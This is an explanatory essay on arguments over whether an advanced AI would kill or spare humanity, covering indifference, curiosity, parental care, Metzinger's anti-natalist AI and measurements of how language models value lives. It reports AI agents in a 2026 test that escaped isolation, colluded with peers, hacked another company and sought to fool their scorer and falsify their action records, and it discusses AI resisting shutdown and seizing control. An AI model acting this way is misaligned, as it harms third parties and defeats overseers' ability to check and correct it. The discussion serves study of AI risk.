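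People keep some animals they have no use for, which might suggest that an AI would keep people. Soares gives the example of horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car arrived. Many of those left are alive because some people like having them around. He agrees that an AI that liked having people around in this way wouldn't kill them, but he thinks nobody knows how to make one.

On this view, people would matter less to an AI than the popular picture of one that hates humanity suggests. Soares quotes Yudkowsky's line that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else." To hate people, an AI would need a goal that counts their welfare as a negative. If training produces goals that nobody aimed at people, most of those goals will not involve people at all. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that curiosity, boredom and friendship are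 particular, evolved ways of doing work that another kind of mind could do by calculation. The chess program Stockfish, for example, beats the best human players without feeling any anticipation. Their reasoning seems to apply to hatred as well, which helps people deter those who have wronged them, because a machine could deter its enemies without feeling resentment.

If the danger came from an AI's low opinion of humanity, people could try to improve that opinion by behaving better or by keeping the worst of history out of the training data. Neither would protect them from an indifferent AI, which would use their atoms however well or badly they had behaved.

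Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to have the goals people intend), answered in the comments below the post. He thinks an AI takeover would have something like a 50% chance of killing billions of people, so he is hardly a sceptic about the danger. He objects that nearly all the weight rests on the second step, complete indifference, because people would cost so little to spare. He guesses that by killing everyone an AI would increase its resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. If *g* is that gain, and *k* is the share of its resources that the AI would give up to keep people alive, it spares them when

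*k* > *g*.

If *k* is exactly zero, any gain from killing everyone is enough reason for the AI to do it. But if resources were its only reason to kill, an AI with *k* at a millionth would spare people even if killing them gained it a hundred times Christiano's higher figure. He notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would spend more than that on many things they barely care about.

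Soares replied that he had meant only to show what follows if an AI is indifferent, and that the reasons to expect indifference were separate. He seems to be right on that narrow point. But then the argument can't settle whether people would survive, because that depends on whether *k* is zero.

Christiano, a critic of the argument from indifference, thinks other causes of mass death are more likely than an AI casually killing people for their atoms. AI systems at war with one another might seize resources from people to win, and a fairly weak AI might kill many people while taking over. An AI might also have preferences about the Earth or its inhabitants that conflict with human survival. He also allows that an AI might just not like humans very much, a possibility that the argument's defenders dismiss.

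### Whether the fear is a projection

An older objection is that people who fear hostile machines are projecting human traits onto them. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in the 2010s that stories of AI conquest attribute the ambitions of domineering men to intelligence itself. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador similarly argued in 2019 that humans want to dominate and survive because evolution gave them those drives, and that a machine that never went through natural selection would lack them unless someone put them there.

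This is a strong objection to the claim that an AI would come to despise humanity just because it is clever and well informed. It is much weaker against the argument from indifference, which doesn't assume the AI has pride, anger or a love of power. An AI could resist being switched off without any survival instinct, according to the standard argument that very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Pinker that people project human psychology onto machines, but they think optimists also do this when they expect an AI to be curious or grateful.

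According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), hardly any scholarly publications rigorously develop the case against existential risk from AI. One of the more careful versions is a blog post the philosopher Michael Huemer wrote around the time of GPT-4, *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?* Huemer argues that a chatbot only multiplies and adds numbers, so there is no reason to think it has understanding or desires. Without desires, he says, an AI could exterminate humanity only by accident. But extermination would take a long, complicated plan that countered everything people did to save themselves, and only a tiny fraction of the things a machine might do would amount to such a plan. He concludes that the weights that do best in training are very unlikely to also be among the few that lead to extinction.

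He supports this with the case of a self-driving Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 as she wheeled a bicycle across a road. The software detected her six seconds before the impact but did not recognise her as a person in time, and the car failed to brake. It did not swerve to follow her as she moved out of the way, which a machine planning to kill her might have done.

Huemer's argument about probability applies to a machine that acts by chance, but not to one that searches for actions that achieve its goal. A chess player with about 30 legal moves at each of 40 turns has some 10⁵⁹ possible sequences to choose from, and very few of them beat a grandmaster. Chess programs find one of those few game after game because they are built to. A commenter on the post made the related point that AlphaZero pursues victory whether or not it is conscious. Once a system can plan, the complexity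 of a plan no longer makes it unlikely, so Huemer would have to show that the goal is unlikely.

Harmful goals may not be so improbable. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which sets out the standard argument before criticising it, gives the example of an AI whose only objective is to maximise a company's revenue. It might serve the company well for years, until it had enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harm everyone else. A company might choose this goal deliberately, so it would not have to arise by chance. According to the same argument, there are also theoretical reasons to expect machine learning to produce goals that differ from the ones developers trained for.

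Huemer also expects that if an AI does have desires, its makers will give it kind ones, and he observes that intelligent people are less inclined than others to harm anyone. He grants as a fair objection that people have slaughtered and enslaved one another, so an AI modelled on human minds might treat humans the same way once it had more power. He answers that developers should not model the AI on the average human, but could perhaps have it imitate the best people they know.

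Pretraining produces something close to what he advises against, a model that imitates all sorts of people and may acquire human motives in the process. Post-training is partly an attempt to follow his other suggestion by selecting a decent character. Learning by imitation weakens the anthropomorphism objection. Pinker was rejecting the idea that intelligence automatically brings human vices, but a model could also acquire them by learning to reproduce human behaviour. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) similarly argues that language models do not pursue the arbitrary, hard-to-comprehend goals of the classic arguments but bring risks of their own.

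Human motives might also be safer than alien ones. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even advanced systems that learn by imitating people would probably not cause human extinction. Intuitively, a faithful copy of a person would do what that person would do, and very few people would exterminate humanity. But developers also train the most capable current agents by reinforcement learning to succeed at tasks, which can reward actions that the people being imitated would not have taken.

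### An attack with no verdict on humanity

In July 2026, AI agents did deliberate harm with no apparent opinion of the people they harmed. OpenAI was testing thousands of agents on hacking problems, some of which were accidentally impossible to solve. About 1,200 of the agents, which were supposed to be isolated, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined what the agents were trying to achieve in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the investigators work at METR, which tests the abilities of AI agents, and the third works at the safety organisation Redwood Research.

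Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents apparently attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had little need to steal the answers because they had already found a way to produce answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Even when agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, their written reasoning in the cases examined was about deceiving the scorer, never about deceiving humans.

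The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined in anyway. Like the con man, they could tell what people would object to, and it did not stop them. Their case also shows why it is a mistake to draw general lessons from the Uber crash, because they took a long series of deliberate steps to break into another company, a goal nobody had given them.

The incident fits the argument from indifference only in part. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents also joined because they were generally inclined to help their "peers", which looks more like a social motive than a calculation about scores. That inclination might come from human writing or from later training. The investigators spent six days on site and inferred motives largely from what the agents wrote while working, which may not fully record what drove them. Still, the evidence they found suggests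 that the agents were responding to the scorer and to each other, and it shows no sign of a grievance against people.

### The hope that a curious AI would keep people

Some people hope that an AI that understood humanity would protect it. In 2023, Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, argued for building an AI that tries to understand the universe. He reasoned that a curious AI would want to keep people because a universe with people is more interesting than one without them.

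Yudkowsky and Soares reply first that a superintelligence probably wouldn't be curious in the human sense. Every capable agent needs to find things out, but it can decide what to investigate by estimating how useful the information is likely to be. Their example is an AI that wants to eat the best possible cheesecake. It might use up a whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then turn all the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it found and never experiment again. An AI that studied people this way would stop once further study was no longer worthwhile.

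This reply is weaker for AI systems that learn from human writing, and its proponents concede that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as people do. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* gives their other reply, which does not depend on this point. It argues that even an AI with a real taste for interesting things could almost certainly make something more interesting than humans out of the same matter. Such an AI might also be content with a record of us, perhaps a digital file of how our atoms used to be arranged.

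An AI could find people interesting and still treat them badly, just as entomologists kill and pin many of the beetles that fascinate them most. Musk's argument from curiosity gives an AI some reason to keep a few people alive for as long as they can still surprise it, but no reason to leave them free or happy. To supply that reason, he would have to show that people are most interesting when they run their own lives, and that an AI would think this outweighs the disadvantages of letting them do so.

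### A small amount of kindness

Christiano's argument relies on a much weaker assumption than Musk's. An AI would only have to care about people enough to give up a tiny share of its resources, even if it wasn't fascinated by them or didn't like them very much. He thinks most minds have messy preferences, and that there are many ways an AI could come to care slightly about the civilisation that made it. He knows of no convincing account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI would not care at all.

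Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that slight care would probably take the wrong form. An AI that devoted a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish without safeguards, until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them, since they are the most numerous animals. Its other preferences would also interfere. They note that even humans who love nature might remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI fond of humans might likewise want to change them.

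Soares and Christiano disagree less than they seem to. In his reply to Christiano, Soares called it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he would not count people as having survived if the AI replaced them with an improved imitation. Their main disagreement is therefore about whether an AI that cared a little would care about actual people and what they actually want. Christiano's argument seems stronger on whether some humans would survive, because an AI trained on human writing would have a very detailed idea of what people mean by staying alive. Soares's reply is more convincing on whether the future would be good, since the AI would have to get far more right.

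Estimates of *k* are guesses, since nobody has measured it. Another commenter put the chance that an AI which had taken over would kill more than 99% of people at 50%, then revised it to about 20%. A trillionth of kindness also wouldn't help much in the situations that worry Christiano most. An AI that is fighting a rival, or isn't yet strong enough to be safe from humans, may gain far more from killing people than a little extra energy.

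### Parental care

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that developers should make AI systems care for people as a mother cares for her baby. He thought it hopeless to try to dominate these systems because he predicted that any smart AI agent would quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to gain more control (Fortune, 2025). In another Fortune report, he called a mother and her baby the only example he could cite of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one.

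The proposal has an advantage over restraints, which an AI might try to remove. The columnist Shelly Palmer quotes Hinton as saying that most caring AI mothers would not want to lose the maternal instinct, because they would not want us to die. As in the titanium cubes example, an agent that cares about something will usually resist becoming one that doesn't, so if developers could instil the right kind of care, the AI itself would help to preserve it.

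Nobody has shown how to give an AI a nurturing instinct. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun called Hinton's idea a simplified version of his own proposal, which is to design systems that can act only to fulfil set goals, within guardrails such as empathy and subservience to humans. He said engineers could hardwire equivalents of the parental instincts that evolution hardwired into animals. Developers of current language models don't hardwire goals, but reward behaviour and hope that this instils the disposition they want.

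In *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?*, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the related hope that AI would love us as its parents. They point out that few species care for their parents, and that humans came to do so through a long list of evolutionary accidents. This argument does not apply well to Hinton's version, in which the AI is the parent, because almost all mammals and birds look after their young. Another of their arguments does apply. Natural selection "trained" people to leave many descendants, and people ended up wanting other things that used to go with having descendants. Training an AI to love its makers could likewise make it devoted to something that merely went along with love in training. They suggest such an AI might keep people alive against their will, or stop them from having children while making the last generation comfortable.

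Even if an AI cared for humanity as a mother cares for her baby, humanity could be safe and well loved and still have lost control, as the literature on AI risk uses the term. A mother gives in to her baby's crying, but she doesn't let the baby decide where the family lives. Most babies also eventually grow up and take over their own affairs, which Hinton's comparison doesn't account for.

### Learning what people prefer

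In one well-known approach to alignment, the AI is supposed to study people closely. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. These machines would start out uncertain about what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. Their uncertainty would give them a reason to accept correction.

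Suppose a machine estimates that its plan has an 80% chance of benefiting its user by 10 units and a 20% chance of harming her by 20 units. If it goes ahead at once, the expected value to her is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Asking first raises this to 0.8 × 10 = 8 if she blocks the plan only when it is bad, so a machine whose goal is her benefit will ask.

The con man also forms beliefs about what the widow wants and revises them as he watches her, but he uses them for his own gain, while Russell's machine would use them for her benefit. The machine's objective protects her, and learning about her only helps the machine pursue it. Present methods have trouble getting that objective right because the approval of human raters is an imperfect sign of what is good for people, just as the widow approves of the con man until she learns that he has taken her money.

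Better knowledge of the user can also weaken the machine's reason to ask her before acting. Suppose she mistakenly blocks one good plan in ten. When the machine is 80% sure of its plan, asking is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 = 7.2, which is still better than the 4 it expects from going ahead without asking. If it learns enough about her to be 99% sure, going ahead is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7 and asking is worth only 0.99 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.9, so it no longer asks. She is better off if its confidence is justified. But if training gave it a slightly wrong idea of what is good for her, it will be just as confident and will interpret her objections as more mistakes.

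In a note to their discussion of slight kindness, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI could in principle pursue what people want without anyone listing it all. They think current training methods can't achieve this. They also consider it less important than getting an AI to let people correct it, even when the correction would drastically change what it does next. In the example, a machine that accepted correction would have to keep asking even when it was 99% sure of its plan and expected her to be wrong.

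## The argument that an AI would judge humanity morally and act on the verdict

An AI that wants what is best for people, but is sure they are wrong about what that is, might decide that they would be better off not existing. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger has given the most developed version of this argument, in which the AI acts out of compassion for people. In a simpler version, an AI condemns people for what they do to other animals and acts on the animals' behalf. The AI has moral concerns of its own in both versions, so there is no need to explain how mere knowledge of people could become a motive. But the two arguments run into different problems.

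### Metzinger's scenario

Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines a superintelligence that is better than people at everything, including moral reasoning. It arrives at anti-natalism, the view that coming into existence has negative value, so that people should not procreate. Its reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The AI shares our values. It is altruistic and respects people's interests, so it is not misaligned in the usual sense.
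2. It knows our minds better than we do, including the biases that evolution built into them.
3. It finds that conscious creatures suffer far more often than they notice, and that almost none of them has a life with a positive or even neutral balance.
4. It finds that suffering matters more than joy. Suffering has an urgency that joy lacks, and most people already think it more pressing to help someone in pain than to make a contented person happier.
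5. No one can suffer from not existing.
6. It would therefore be best for all future conscious beings on Earth never to exist.
7. People can't see this because of existence bias, Metzinger's name for the tendency of evolved creatures to prolong their existence even when it is not in their interest.
8. The AI acts to bring biological life to an end.

Metzinger is vague about how the AI would act on its verdict. He writes that it "decides to act benevolently", and later imagines it trying to convince people that the time has come to end biological life peacefully.

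He offers the scenario as a tool for thinking and assigns it no probability. He claims that one can describe such an AI without contradiction. He also says the scenario doesn't require moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. In his view, moral statements are neither true nor false, and the AI only looks for the best way to make people's existing moral intuitions consistent.

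This makes the argument harder for a sceptic about moral facts to dismiss, but it also means the AI's verdict has only as much authority as the intuitions the AI started from. The wish to go on living is one of the strongest of these intuitions, so the AI needs a good reason to set it aside.

### Whether life is worse than it seems

The third and fourth premises make different kinds of claim, which a little arithmetic can separate. Suppose someone has *j* pleasant hours in a day and *s* unpleasant ones, and that an unpleasant hour counts *w* times as much as a pleasant one. The balance of the day is

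*j* − *w* × *s*.

With 14 pleasant hours and 2 unpleasant ones, the balance is negative only if *w*, the weight of an unpleasant hour relative to a pleasant one, is more than 7. To conclude that such a life is bad, the AI must either find that the person has miscounted her hours or give suffering a very large weight. Research on people could show that she had miscounted, but not that an hour of toothache outweighs eight hours of contentment, because that is a judgment about value.

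Metzinger concedes that the empirical premise "might be false". The philosopher Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, cites figures to support a gloomy view, for example that some 712 million people (about 9% of humanity) live in extreme poverty and 280 million (about 3.5%) suffer from depression. That is an appalling amount of suffering, but it doesn't establish that the average life contains more bad than good, because nobody has added up the good hours for comparison.

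The AI might answer that existence bias makes people overrate their lives. Evolution plausibly made us cling to life. Metzinger thinks we will do almost anything to go on existing, and he connects this with what the Buddha called *bhava-taṇhā*, the craving for existence. But an evolved attitude isn't necessarily mistaken. Evolution also made pain feel urgent, because an animal that ignored a burn would soon die. If an evolutionary origin discredits the wish to live, it equally discredits the sense of urgency that leads the AI to rank suffering above joy.

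Existence bias also makes the theory hard to test. The theory predicts that people will reject the AI's verdict, so their rejection can't count as evidence against it. A careful AI would look for evidence less likely to be distorted by the bias, for instance by asking people at random moments how they feel instead of whether their lives are worth living.

The fifth premise is true, but nobody enjoys not existing either. To conclude that never existing is better than a mixed life, the AI needs something like the asymmetry defended by the philosopher David Benatar, who holds that the absence of pain is good, while the absence of pleasure is merely not bad. Someone who treats pain and pleasure alike will think the world is worse off when a child who would have had a happy life never exists, even if no particular person is worse off.

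### Whose ethics the AI would apply

The most detailed critique of Metzinger's argument is Lukas Gloor's *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to reduce suffering. Gloor agrees that existence bias is a useful idea and that there are many reasons to put reducing suffering first, but he objects mainly to the first premise. He argues that there is probably no uniquely correct way to teach an AI "ethics", so its builders would have to decide what they meant by the word before the AI could start.

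Builders who try to avoid the decision by letting the AI learn from examples still have to choose the examples, label them, and decide what the AI should infer from them. If it infers people's values from their behavior, it will see them look both ways before crossing the road and have children, and the method will prevent it from concluding that they are biased. If it instead works out what better informed and more principled versions of them would want, it has to resolve the conflicts within each person's mind, which can be done in many ways. An anti-natalist verdict would therefore depend partly on choices the builders have already made.

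Gloor also objects that Metzinger's scenario deals only with how lives feel and leaves out people's goals and what gives their lives meaning. A novelist may spend ten mostly miserable years on a book and be glad she did. An AI that counted only how she felt during those years would misunderstand her and conclude that she had wasted them.

Gloor then asks what people should do if the AI reached its verdict and could not persuade them by honest argument. They might conclude that they were too short-sighted to see the truth, or that they had set up the inquiry badly and should treat the verdict as just one interpretation of what they ought to value. He doesn't want to rule out the first response, because people have often had moral blind spots. But he also doesn't want open-ended moral inquiry to end in "progress" unrelated to anything people now care about.

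A human veto seems reasonable here even for someone who trusts the AI a good deal, because if people wrongly agree, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. They can still reverse a wrong refusal, although more generations will suffer before they do. A convinced anti-natalist would reply that this suffering is the harm to be prevented, so the argument for waiting will not persuade everyone.

### From discouraging births to ending lives

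The AI's conclusion is about future beings, so it doesn't imply that anyone alive should die. Metzinger points out that anti-natalists generally do not demand killing. According to Torres, Benatar distinguishes a "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children, from a "killing-extinction", and accepts only the first.

The AI's own reasoning might not stop there. Metzinger leaves open whether it would give avoiding suffering absolute priority or only extra weight. If the priority is absolute, joy counts for nothing, and killing everyone painlessly tonight would prevent all future human suffering. Letting humanity die out would be worse by this measure, because the last generations would grow old in an emptying world. Benatar himself thinks their lives might be so miserable that creating some new people to ease the decline could be justified. An AI that only added up suffering would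 therefore prefer to kill everyone painlessly, unless it also had a rule against killing.

Death frustrates nearly all of a person's plans and wishes, but Metzinger's AI counts a frustrated preference only if it is "consciously experienced." Someone who dies instantly in her sleep never experiences the frustration of her plans, so they would not protect her. This reasoning is close to the ancient philosopher Epicurus's view that death does not harm the person who dies. Most people reject that view, and an AI that had truly adopted human values would presumably reject it too.

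In Metzinger's alternative, Scenario 2, the AI changes our minds so that life goes well. Meditation, new drugs or neurotechnology might give people's lives a positive balance, or free them from the opposition between pleasure and pain. If the AI reduced the unpleasant part of the day in the example above from two hours to six minutes, the balance would be 15.9 − 0.1*w*, which is positive if *w* is less than 159. An AI that gave suffering extra weight would then probably prefer that people live, but one that gave it absolute priority would still prefer no suffering to six minutes of it. Metzinger adds that even if all 7.3 billion people became "vegan Buddhas", wild animals would go on suffering, and perhaps not even a superintelligence could prevent that.

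Gloor prefers Scenario 2 because he thinks a vision of the future should have the broadest possible support, and few people would support universal anti-natalism. He also wants safeguards, because a small mistake on the way to utopia could produce something much worse than the present. His case for Scenario 2 assumes that people would agree to it. An AI that rewired their brains without asking would override their wishes, as would one that secretly sterilised them.

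Whether the AI may override a refusal depends on what it means to respect someone's values. A doctor may be certain that an operation would help a patient who refuses it. If he cares only about her interests, he has a reason to operate anyway, but most people think the decision should be hers. Metzinger writes that his AI fully respects people's interests and moral intuitions. Those intuitions surely include the belief that the patient should decide, so an AI that shared our values would need our consent.

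The AI could attribute the refusal to existence bias and discount it, much as the overconfident machine in the earlier example attributed its user's objections to error.

The first and last premises are therefore in tension. If the AI respects people's values, it can argue for anti-natalism but not impose it, and Metzinger predicts that the large majority of people could never accept it. The AI would then explain its findings, and people would go on having children. To end biological life, it would have to stop respecting one of the values it was supposed to share. That could happen if its builders taught it to care about people's welfare but not about their consent.

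### Condemning humans for what they do to animals

The second version of the argument comes from Amodei's list of ways an AI might turn on people. Starting from moral ideas it has read, or from instructions about how to behave morally, the AI decides that exterminating humanity is justifiable because humans eat animals or have driven some species extinct. He doesn't spell out the reasoning, but it would need something like these premises:

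1. People have caused animals vast suffering and wiped out whole species.
2. This is a terrible wrong.
3. Everyone shares the guilt, or everyone will do more harm if allowed to live.
4. Death is a just punishment for this, or the best way to prevent more of it.
5. The deaths of innocent people do not count enough to change the verdict.

Many thoughtful people accept the first two premises, and an AI could accept them without being deranged. The later premises are much harder to defend.

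If the killing is a punishment, the AI needs a theory of collective guilt, because humanity includes babies, lifelong vegetarians and people campaigning to close factory farms. Retributivists, who believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, insist that punishment fall only on the guilty and be in proportion to the offence. Even a retributivist who thought that eating meat was as bad as murder would have no reason to execute a baby because her parents ate meat.

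If the AI's aim is to prevent further harm, it doesn't need to find anyone guilty, but killing people has to be better than the alternatives. An AI powerful enough to exterminate humanity could presumably close the slaughterhouses, or make meat without animals and sell it for less than chicken. Utilitarians, who want the greatest total welfare, would count the human losses as well as the animal gains. Closing the farms would help farmed animals as much as extermination would, with a tiny fraction of the harm to people, so utilitarians would prefer it however much weight they gave to animals, provided they gave people some weight too. The case for closing the farms instead is weaker if the AI can kill people but not govern them, or if it thinks that people destroy wild habitats just by living as they do.

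Other moral theories reject the killing more directly. A follower of Kant would say that innocent people have a right not to be killed for the sake of a better world. Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, and everyone alive could reasonably reject a principle that allowed an AI to kill them.

The moral theories that best support this argument are probably those that value species and ecosystems for their own sake. But Torres reports that most environmentalists who would like humanity to disappear rule out killing. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement asks people to stop having children, and its motto is "May we live long and die out". The Gaia Liberation Front, by contrast, openly calls for exterminating humanity. Its 1994 statement of purpose is subtitled *A Modest Proposal*, like Jonathan Swift's satire about eating babies.

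These objections show that the AI would be reasoning badly, but it might do so anyway. Amodei's example describes a malfunction, and people have committed massacres because of worse arguments. A model trained on vast amounts of human writing may well have absorbed extreme views along with sensible ones. His remark about instructions is also worrying, because it means that developers' own efforts to make a model moral could start the problem. A developer who taught a model to care deeply about animals, but not to respect limits on what it may do for them, would be supplying the second premise without the safeguards that normally accompany it.

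A related argument is that people often justify using animals by pointing out that humans are more intelligent, so they could hardly complain if a superintelligence used the same excuse to treat them as it liked. This may be awkward for people who rely on that justification, but at most it gives the AI permission to harm them, not a reason to. An AI that condemns people for their treatment of animals also can't consistently use the excuse, because it has already decided that superior intelligence does not justify cruelty.

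### Whether extinction caused by an AI would be bad

How bad human extinction would be is a separate question from whether an AI would have good reason to cause it. Torres, who is quite sceptical that AI will kill everyone, distinguishes the process of going extinct from the later state of being extinct, and sorts views on how bad extinction would be into three families.

People who hold equivalence views think extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths in the process of going extinct. People who hold further-loss views think the absence of humanity would itself be bad, because of the happiness, art, science and friendship that would never exist. Pro-extinctionists think the absence of humanity would be better than its continued existence. Torres applies these views to an AI that kills everyone and to one that persuades everyone to stop having children, so that humanity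 dies out over about 120 years.

| View | The AI persuades everyone | The AI kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Not bad, if the arguments are honest and nobody suffers | Very bad, because of the suffering and the lives cut short |
| Further-loss | Very bad, because of everything that is lost | Very bad, both for the victims and because of everything that is lost |
| Pro-extinctionist | Very good | Very bad while it happens, but better afterwards |

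Nearly everyone, including most pro-extinctionists, agrees that killing humanity would be terrible. People disagree most sharply about the peaceful ending that Metzinger seems to have in mind. Torres mostly favours the equivalence view, on which such an ending would not be wrong if people were persuaded honestly. But the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

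Some writers with further-loss views estimate that the future could contain at least 10⁵⁸ people living in computer simulations. On that estimate, even the violent deaths of eight billion people would be a small part of the loss. An AI with this view would reject Metzinger's conclusion, but it might not be much safer for the people now alive. If it judged outcomes by total happiness, it could replace them with happier digital beings. Under some definitions, this would not count as human extinction. Bostrom, for example, has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include the AI itself.

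### How current models value human lives

Nobody can test Metzinger's superintelligence, but researchers have tried to measure how today's models value human lives. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes and asked which they would prefer. For example, a model might have to choose between saving a child from a terminal illness and receiving a kayak. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times and put the options in both orders.

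They then looked for a set of scores that would explain the choices. Each outcome *x* gets an average score *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) ÷ √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) ),

where Φ turns the gap between the scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Such scores predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The largest models also very seldom went round in circles, preferring one outcome to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have coherent values.

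To compare lives, the researchers asked about different numbers of people from different groups. For each group, they fitted a curve of the form *a* ln(*N*) + *b* to the model's scores for saving *N* people. They then used the curves to calculate how many lives in one group the model would trade for one in another. OpenAI's GPT-4o would apparently give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist's. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

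These exchange rates sound more extreme than the choices behind them may have been. Suppose *a* is 0.3 for both countries, and the score for saving one Japanese person is 0.69 higher than for saving one American. Because of the logarithm, it takes ten Americans to make up the difference, since 0.3 × ln(10) is about 0.69. But if the two variances add up to 1, the model would choose one Japanese person over one American only about three times in four.

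Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, showed how much the result depends on the form of the question. They asked GPT-4o to compare the lives of people from 11 countries on a scale from a strong preference for one country to a strong preference for the other. When the scale had a neutral midpoint, the model chose "No preference" for every pair of countries. When they removed it, an unequal ranking reappeared. They averaged the model's ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so they did not exactly replicate the earlier study.

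Mazeika and colleagues partly answered this kind of criticism. They found that a model with no preference tends to choose the same letter when the options are swapped, which averages out to an even split across the two orders. Forcing a choice therefore need not create a ranking where no preference exists. They also reported that GPT-4o's scores stayed much the same when they translated the questions into other languages, reworded them or buried them in long programming tasks. They had already noted that the model may deny favouritism if asked directly. The ranking probably reflects something GPT-4o learned, but a model that declines to rank lives whenever it can is a poor example of an AI with a settled verdict about whose lives matter.

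Models' answers to other moral questions also vary with wording and language. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeats a study of the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. In the original study, GPT-4o had seemed less willing to make this trade than OpenAI's reasoning models. When the new prompt described the case without naming it and no longer asked for advice, GPT-4o chose to sacrifice the one person 99 to 100% of the time, as the reasoning models did. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) reports that models accepted limits on human rights more often in Chinese and Hindi than in English and Spanish. Such results make it risky to infer a model's moral outlook from a single set of questions.

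Even a stable ranking might have no effect on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini. They first repeated the forced-choice method and again found coherent rankings, with fitted scores that correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, framed as a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Three other language models compared the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

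If the models had cared about the outcomes, they should have written better when they stood to gain a preferred one. Entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the comparisons (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), no different from chance. The models wrote no better even to save 1,000 human lives than with nothing at stake. They could do better, since entries written after a plea to try hard won 76.8% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that seemingly misaligned preferences of this kind are not necessarily a safety concern, though they did not test the most capable models.

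This is good evidence that the rankings don't work like human desires, at least in the models tested, but weaker evidence that they have no effect at all. A conscientious translator might also do equally good work whichever charity received the prize, but still favour one when asked where to send a donation. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict the donation advice they gave. A bias about whose lives matter would do more harm in donation advice than in an essay competition.

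Zhou and Ackerman also found one case in which the purpose of the work did matter. When winning would fund something harmful, the models' entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries written for no stated cause, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. The models seem to have done worse work for causes that people generally condemn. But the researchers had picked causes that developers had probably trained models to oppose, so the models may simply have shown a reluctance learned in post-training, without reaching a verdict of their own.

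## The argument that an AI would expect humans to attack or break agreements

An AI with no moral opinion of people could still expect trouble from them. In this version of the worry, its human model supplies only a forecast, and the forecast gives it a reason to act before people do:

1. The AI has goals that people don't share, and it has to keep running and hold resources to pursue them.
2. It predicts that people will shut it down, fight it for those resources, or go back on any promise to leave it alone.
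3. It would do better by attacking than by waiting or making a deal.
4. It therefore attacks.

The first premise usually comes from instrumental convergence. The second is easy to believe in its mildest form. Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that software companies routinely replace old versions of their products. An AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less to the owner than one whose goals overlap by 80%. Under current law the AI is the owner's property, and if it resisted, the government would almost certainly take the owner's side. An AI could foresee all this just by knowing how companies treat software, even if it didn't think badly of people.

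The third premise is much less obvious, because fighting is expensive even for the winner.

### Why a deal usually beats a war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders fight wars instead of making a deal. War destroys lives and resources, so whatever its outcome, both sides would have been better off agreeing to that outcome without fighting. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein asks the same question about a conflict between humanity and AI systems with roughly human abilities.

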